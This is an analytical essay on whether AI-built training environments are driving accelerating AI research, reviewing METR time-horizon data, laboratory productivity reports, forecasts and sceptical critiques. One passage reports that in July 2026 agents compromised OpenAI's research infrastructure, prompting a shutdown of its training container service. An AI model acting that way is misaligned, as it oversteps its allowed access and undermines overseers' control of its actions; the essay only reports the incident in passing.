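Saved labour is the easiest benefit of better simulators to calculate. Suppose that building training environments takes 20 of every 100 hours of research effort. If it took no time and nothing else changed, the same research would take 80 hours and run 100/80 = 1.25 times as fast. If environments took 5% of the effort, the speedup would be only about 1.05, and if they took half, it would be 2. The gain happens only once, because the time spent on environments can't fall below zero. It raises the pace of research but not the returns, so it can't take the software loop past the threshold by itself.

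The 20% figure is only an illustration. Cunningham and colleagues found very few estimates of what AI companies spend on data. They propose that the companies publish their spending or that outsiders estimate it from data suppliers' accounts.

Training in a simulated environment takes computing power, even if the environment costs nothing to build. A hard command-line task can cost about a dollar to generate, but the model in the SPADE experiment attempted each new environment 32 times, using chips that could have run other experiments. If the saving is entirely in labour and raises effective labour by 25%, σ is 1, and labour and computing power have equal weight, research speeds up by only 12%. If the extra practice also takes a fifth of the computing power for experiments, the gain disappears, because 1.25 × 0.8 = 1. In that case, research gets slightly slower if σ is below 1.

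This calculation leaves out the gains in agent capability that the environments are mainly meant to produce. If better environments improve every later model, they can be worth much more than the labour they save. At 9% per point, a model that scores two and a half points higher on the index would speed up research about as much as eliminating all the environment-building work in the first calculation. Such gains could recur in every round of the simulator loop, as long as each round produced better environments.

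*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) explains why capability can matter more than efficiency. In its model, greater efficiency lets each chip do more of the research tasks that AI can already do, while greater capability reduces the share of tasks that only people can do. Extra work on one task is a poor substitute for missing work on another, so a thousand more coding agents help little if the project is waiting for somebody to decide which experiment to run. Training agents in a simulator to make that decision could remove the delay. The model leaves out limits on computing power for experiments.

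Simulators could also help large numbers of AI researchers work in parallel. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives the example of a robot factory. Engineers can't double its productivity in ten minutes, however many join the project, because they have to find, make and test several improvements one after another. An accurate simulator of the production line would let them test many changes at once.

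Standard growth models assume that doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same proportion. Trammell argues that only a limited number of researchers can do useful work in parallel at any given time. If that limit rises too slowly, automated research could speed up progress without making it keep accelerating, even if the historical returns are above 1. Simulators could raise the limit, but some steps in a training run still have to happen in order.

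None of these studies estimates how much recent AI progress came from training environments. Davidson and Houlden assume that half came from more computing power and half from better software (algorithms, data, fine-tuning and harnesses). On that assumption, environments, as one part of software, contributed at most half. Cunningham and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's argument that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data. If he is right, environments could contribute a lot, because they are a growing source of training data. Cunningham and colleagues think that filtering existing text gives a one-time boost, whereas AI systems could help supply new data and design better environments.

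### Lambert's objections

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert agrees that data is central to progress but doubts that AI can automate the work. Lambert's Interconnects article *State of play of AI progress* responds to AI 2027, a 2025 scenario in which AI research eventually runs at least a hundred times as fast. Lambert argues that such speedups would require research to be limited mainly by programming and the efficient use of chips. In practice, researchers spend much of their time examining data, developing intuitions and taking risks on ideas they can't fully justify. On the Tülu 3 project, for example, Lambert and colleagues found that a small set of artificial instructions unexpectedly improved a model's mathematics and reasoning. Lambert calls this a lucky find rather than something an agent could have reached by steadily improving a score.

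Lambert is also sceptical that reinforcement learning will spread easily to new fields. Like Lee, Lambert contrasts real work with games such as Go, where the training environment contains everything relevant to the task. Different fields require different kinds of action, and the real world keeps changing, so some training only maintains existing performance. Lambert expects progress in new fields to be slow, as in robotics.

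Scarce computing power and growing complexity also limit the returns. Lambert thinks that companies short of chips are unlikely to give automated researchers billions of dollars' worth of them, since most chips already go to fairly predictable improvements in the next model. As AI systems combine more parts, such as search, memory and code execution, improving any one part makes less difference to the whole.

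In a comment on the essay, Ryan Greenblatt replied that AI 2027 already allows for much of this. The scenario attributes only a fivefold speedup to AI systems that can do all the programming, and Greenblatt expects about threefold. The 25-fold speedup comes later, from systems that are better than people at every part of AI research, including the messy work with data. AI 2027 assumes that human researchers without AI help would need about five years to get from the first system to the second. Greenblatt therefore sees the dispute as partly about how much automated programming helps and how long the next step takes.

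Events since 2025 have weakened some of Lambert's objections. OpenAI's 100-fold increase suggests that companies will give AI systems a growing share of scarce chips when the results justify it. Lambert also pointed to the lack of AI discoveries, but AI systems have since produced many new mathematical results. Computers can check mathematical proofs, however, so these results are weaker evidence of AI's ability to do the intuitive work Lambert describes. Some evidence on that work comes from a study by Anthropic staff, cited by Cunningham and colleagues. It reported that the company's Mythos Preview model made better research decisions than people 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for models released in 2025. But a single decision is easier to evaluate than a research programme, whose value may become clear only after months of experiments.

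## What the measured pace of AI progress shows, and what forecasters make of it

If AI already speeds up AI research, new models should be improving faster than they used to. Several measurements suggest that they are, mostly on tasks that a computer can check. It is much harder to tell how much of the acceleration AI itself caused, and the published figures don't separate out any contribution from simulators.

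### Time horizons

METR measures time horizons on tasks that skilled people have also attempted. Most are software tasks with complete instructions and a result that a program can score. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR fits a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from the time a task takes people, and uses the curve to calculate the horizon. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 1.5 and 3 hours, the model always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

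Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks, according to METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The table compares the update's doubling time with earlier ones from *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025).

| Period | Time to double | Growth in a year at that pace |
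|---|---|---|
| Long-run trend, as of 2025 | 210 days | 3.3-fold |
| 2024 | 185 days | 3.9-fold |
| January to August 2025 | 135 days | 6.5-fold |
| November 2026 update | 3.6 months (about 110 days) | 10-fold |

The shrinking doubling time suggests growth faster than exponential, but these figures come from different sets of tasks, and they would also fit a single switch from a slower exponential to a faster one. Selecting individual models can even make growth appear to slow. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites horizons of four minutes in March 2024, an hour and a half a year later and 12 hours a year after that as evidence that progress is accelerating, but those horizons grew 22-fold in the first year and only eightfold in the second.

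The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons themselves. METR (2026) acknowledged that, in an earlier version of the test, it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours and estimated the rest. If estimates for all tasks were 50% too high, every horizon would be too high by the same factor and the doubling time wouldn't change. If only the estimates for the longest tasks were 50% too high, the newest models would appear about two months further ahead than they are. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data in several ways and found that the doubling time never moved by more than 10%, although the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The reanalysis couldn't test whether METR had given the hardest tasks to its most skilled people, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are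 and hide some of the growth.

### Work that is harder to check

The November update also covered tasks that require judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models asked to design new evaluations for METR's researchers produced none that the researchers considered useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The first result bears on premise 1 because designing an evaluation is much like designing a training environment with its verifier. Models that can build thousands of practice tasks from existing software may still be poor at deciding what is worth testing. However, Kinniment and colleagues find that models are improving on tasks that are hard to score, so the weakness may not last.

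In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Kelly Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, with people grading the results. No model met Epoch's standard for its employees on any task, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which would be a serious fault in a model that judges attempts during training.

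Fable 5.2's research work averaged 82% of the employee standard and GPT-6.2 Astra's 65%, although the two models score about the same on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Faster growth on such an index is good evidence that models are getting better at what benchmarks test, but weaker evidence that they are getting better at research.

### How the laboratories measure themselves

Anthropic reports that its Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code it merged in May 2026, and that a typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says the second figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median answer was that AI had raised output about fourfold, which the company also thinks is somewhat too high. METR (2026) had already judged an earlier Anthropic survey weak evidence,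 because of its sample size and framing and because people are bad at estimating such effects.

Anthropic's experiments are more informative than its code counts. With each new model, the company repeats a test in which Claude tries to make a small training program run faster. The average speedup rose from about 3-fold in May 2025 to 52-fold in April 2026, while a skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4-fold. In another experiment, Claude agents worked on whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. They closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best possible result, while two human researchers closed 23% in about a week. But people had chosen the problem and the scoring method, and the agents' solution did not transfer cleanly to full-size models. A loop practising on small research tasks would face the same transfer problem.

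Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64% of the time, but this was across 129 moments that Anthropic had picked because a researcher was about to take a wrong turn. At 127 other moments, when the researcher's next step was already strong, the model's suggestion was better only about 20% of the time. The 64% figure is therefore useful for comparing models with each other, but not with people.

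OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) relies mainly on records of how the company's staff work. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was running 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, and the median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day at public prices. Experiments per researcher had reached a record. However, an agent's workday may achieve much less than a person's, and the company's supply of computing power had also grown, which would allow more experiments even without agents. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours still needed somebody to intervene, and very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. OpenAI expects overall progress to speed up less than these figures do.

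Decrypt reported in October 2026 that Google DeepMind, by contrast, had found no significant speedup in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and a person had steered or contributed to about 88% of code changes. The 88% doesn't measure how much time people spent, because a one-line instruction counts the same as a week of work. But the lack of a significant speedup is a reason not to treat a high share of AI-written code as evidence of faster research. In an interview published by The News International in late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, who leads the laboratory, said self-improvement had been a major factor in its recent gains. Both statements could be true if AI's help replaced some other source of progress, or if the effect appeared only recently, but the interview gives no measurement to test either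 explanation.

All three companies have an interest in how people read these numbers. Anthropic published its account while preparing to sell shares to the public (Fortune, 2026), and the business professor Ethan Mollick, quoted in *RSI Is the New AGI*, saw "some marketing" in it alongside sincere belief. A company can also have reasons to report a low number. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at AI doubling the pace of progress, and in August the company wrote in a public report that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR used the private version of that report to calculate that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

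METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned people to use either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours to speed up a script that fine-tunes a model. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8. That is a large gain from one model to a later one, but the study was a pilot with a single task that had a clear score.

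### METR's estimate for Anthropic

The strongest evidence of acceleration is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed researchers and studied internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. With models from all developers included, the figure is 1.4.

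METR guesses that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. If so, AI accounts for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9. Outsiders can't check this estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR also says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

The 1.9 figure also depends on the assumption that a point on the index represents the same amount of progress at every level. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing measure of AI capability has this property. If points near the top of the index are easier to gain than those lower down, steady progress will look like acceleration.

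Even if the figure of 1.9 is correct, it doesn't show whether progress is still accelerating. If progress ran at a rate of 1 until October 2025, it may then have jumped to about 2 and stayed there, or it may have climbed steadily from 1 to about 3. Both give the same average over the year, but only the second is still accelerating. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that the public models alone could fit a single jump when Mythos appeared, with no change in pace before or after. Including Anthropic's unreleased models raises the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Mowshowitz argues that this rules out a single jump, but the added evidence is a few recent data points from one company.

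Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much more research labour it would take to double the pace of AI progress. Cotra works at METR but did not see the redacted evidence. Capability grows through more training compute and better algorithms. If the two used to contribute equally and only algorithms speed up, algorithms must improve three times as fast, since 1 + 3 is twice 1 + 1. If algorithms had supplied two-thirds of the progress, they would have to improve 2.5 times as fast. If computing power for experiments matters as much as labour, a threefold speedup in algorithms takes nine times the labour. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra estimates that labour would have to increase by a factor of 4 to 9, then raises the estimate to about 10 because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report a factor of about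 12.

The squaring step assumes that σ, the ease with which labour can replace computing power, is 1. In Whitfill and Wu's formula with equal weights, a threefold speedup would take about 42 times the labour if σ were 0.67, and no amount of labour would be enough if σ were 0.5. So if METR is right about both the acceleration and its cause, the tightest compute bottlenecks are unlikely. Alternatively, extra computing power may have contributed more to the acceleration than METR thinks.

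### Other reasons for faster progress

Companies have been buying more computing power. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, estimates that the revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. Revenue pays for chips, so capability could accelerate even if AI contributed nothing to research. According to Decrypt, Google DeepMind similarly credited more computing power and organisational investment when its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the laboratory's trend.

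OpenAI's records suggest that computing power is still valuable. In August, new security rules cut the computing power its researchers used for reinforcement learning on its most advanced class of models by 59% in a week. The researchers moved most of that computing power to other models, offsetting about 85% of the decline. If they had had hundreds of agents but too few ideas to test, they would have left more chips idle.

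Companies can also speed up AI progress temporarily by changing how they use their chips. Suppose total training compute triples every year, and a developer raises the share it spends on reinforcement learning from 2% to 50% over two years. Compute for reinforcement learning then grows 225-fold, or 15-fold a year. After that, the share can at most double, and growth falls back towards threefold a year. Skills that depend on reinforcement learning would improve unusually fast for two years and then more slowly, even without any recursive improvement.

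Finally, developers may train models on tasks that resemble the tests. Epoch AI looked for acceleration on several measures and found it on three, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Laboratories have deliberately targeted these fields, where a program can check the answers. Epoch AI found no acceleration on another measure, WeirdML V2, which gives models no outside tools, a setup that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on. However, the WeirdML V2 data from before reasoning models cover only about a year, which makes a change hard to detect.

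### Could simulators be the cause?

If premise 2 is correct, progress should speed up where models have training environments and reliable verifiers, and not elsewhere. Training on similar tasks, usually given as a reason to discount benchmark gains, therefore counts as evidence for the simulator loop. Epoch's pattern is the best sign in the public data that environments contributed to the acceleration. It fits DeepSeek's statement that better data and environments produced almost all the gains in one stage of its training.

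In July 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down the container service it used for training, then restored it with heavy restrictions. Compute for reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams adapted, so training at a leading laboratory evidently depends on having somewhere safe for agents to practise. This was close to a natural experiment on how training environments affect capability, but OpenAI didn't report how the interruption affected its models' capability, which would have been the more useful result.

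None of this supports premise 1, because people may have built the environments. To attribute acceleration to the full loop, a laboratory would have to report what share of its environments AI systems built, how much those environments improved its models, and whether the improved models then built better ones. OpenAI sorts its agents' work into six phases of research, but one category combines code and datasets, so work on environments isn't reported separately. Anthropic gives no figure for that work either. METR saw Anthropic's internal data on reinforcement learning, so some of the relevant evidence may exist in redacted form.

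A laboratory could test part of the question at moderate cost by training two copies of one base model with equal compute, one in the environments the laboratory had in 2025 and the other in those its agents have built since. The difference in the copies' performance on unrelated research tasks would measure how much a year of better environments improved capability.

### Forecasts that build in feedback

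The AI Futures Project, which published AI 2027, uses a model in which AI speeds up research before it can replace researchers. The model's first major milestone is the "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that a leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The model originally used METR's time horizons to estimate how much effective compute (computing power multiplied by software efficiency) an Automated Coder would need. *AI Futures Model* (2025) forecast full automation of coding three to five years later than the AI 2027 model had, largely because the forecasters now expected smaller speedups before that point. By August 2026, the project was also using productivity gains and revenue to estimate progress, and its timelines had shortened slightly.

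METR estimates that AI has already nearly doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic, where people still write the plans. If that is right, the speedups before full automation may be larger than the project assumed in 2025, and that assumption had lengthened its forecast.

Cotra says that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year, and Mowshowitz sees no clear bottleneck that would prevent something similar. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark estimated a more than 60% chance that a model will fully train its own successor by the end of 2028, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). These forecasts depend on premise 6 because they expect each speedup to bring the next one sooner, which one year of data from one company can't establish.

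Surveys add little so far. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* was only a pilot study, and it started from the premise that agents might match people at months-long research projects in under a decade. A 27-hour time horizon would reach 500 hours, about three months of full-time work, in 15 months if it doubled every 3.6 months, or in about two and a half years at the older doubling time of seven months. Both projections would apply only to tasks like METR's.

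### The sceptical case

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares such projections with data from inside OpenAI and Google. It uses the length of task that models complete 80% of the time, rather than the 50% horizon. Extrapolating METR's trend gives an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models in September 2026. Naam calculates that this is 133 times the horizon on OpenAI's real research tasks and 177 times the horizon at Google, which implies horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes.

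Part of the gap comes from what the two kinds of data measure. METR's tasks have complete instructions and a known solution, while a researcher's request may be vague or impossible. If a tenth of requests were impossible, a model would have to succeed at 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. Naam also discusses the objection that Anthropic may simply be ahead of the other two companies. A constant gap, however large, would not affect the rate of growth. More importantly, Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the projections did. Five months is a short period, but the slower growth is evidence that faster progress on benchmarks isn't fully carrying over to real research.

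Naam finds that the real tasks AI can handle are more than a hundred times shorter than AI 2027 projected, while Mowshowitz finds that the speedup of research is several months ahead of the same scenario. Both can be right, because an agent that reliably handles only short tasks can still save a researcher a lot of time if it is given dozens of them a day. In that case, progress first doubled without long time horizons, and it may not double again even if agents reach them.

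### How earlier forecasts have fared

Forecasters have both overestimated and underestimated AI progress, and sometimes the same person has done both within a year or so. Greenblatt thought it plausible that time horizons would reach eight hours by August 2025, but GPT-5's was then a little over two hours. Mowshowitz notes that Greenblatt expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, and METR's estimate for Anthropic was well above that range.

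In January 2026, Cotra predicted a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. Only weeks later, METR estimated about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, and Cotra (2026) called the forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. In November, the best public models reached up to 27 hours on METR's new tasks. The change of tasks makes the comparison inexact, but this is quite close to the original 24 hours, so raising the forecast in response to one noisy measurement would have made it worse.

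The sceptics' record is also mixed. FutureSearch (2025) helped write the AI 2027 timelines but expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long to arrive as its co-authors predicted. Slow progress in 2025 seemed to support that view, but evidence from 2026 has weakened it, though not refuted it.

These forecasts largely leave out training environments. The AI Futures Project's time horizons, productivity gains and revenue would all rise if better environments produced better agents, but none of them measures the environments. Cotra's calculation includes them only as one of many possible improvements in algorithms. Extending a single trend line therefore can't show whether the recent acceleration will last. If it depended on turning existing software projects into practice tasks, progress could slow when those projects run short, as happened in the smaller loops that ran out of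 new tasks. If agents learn to build good environments for open-ended research, the acceleration could continue into the fields where METR and Epoch still find models weak.
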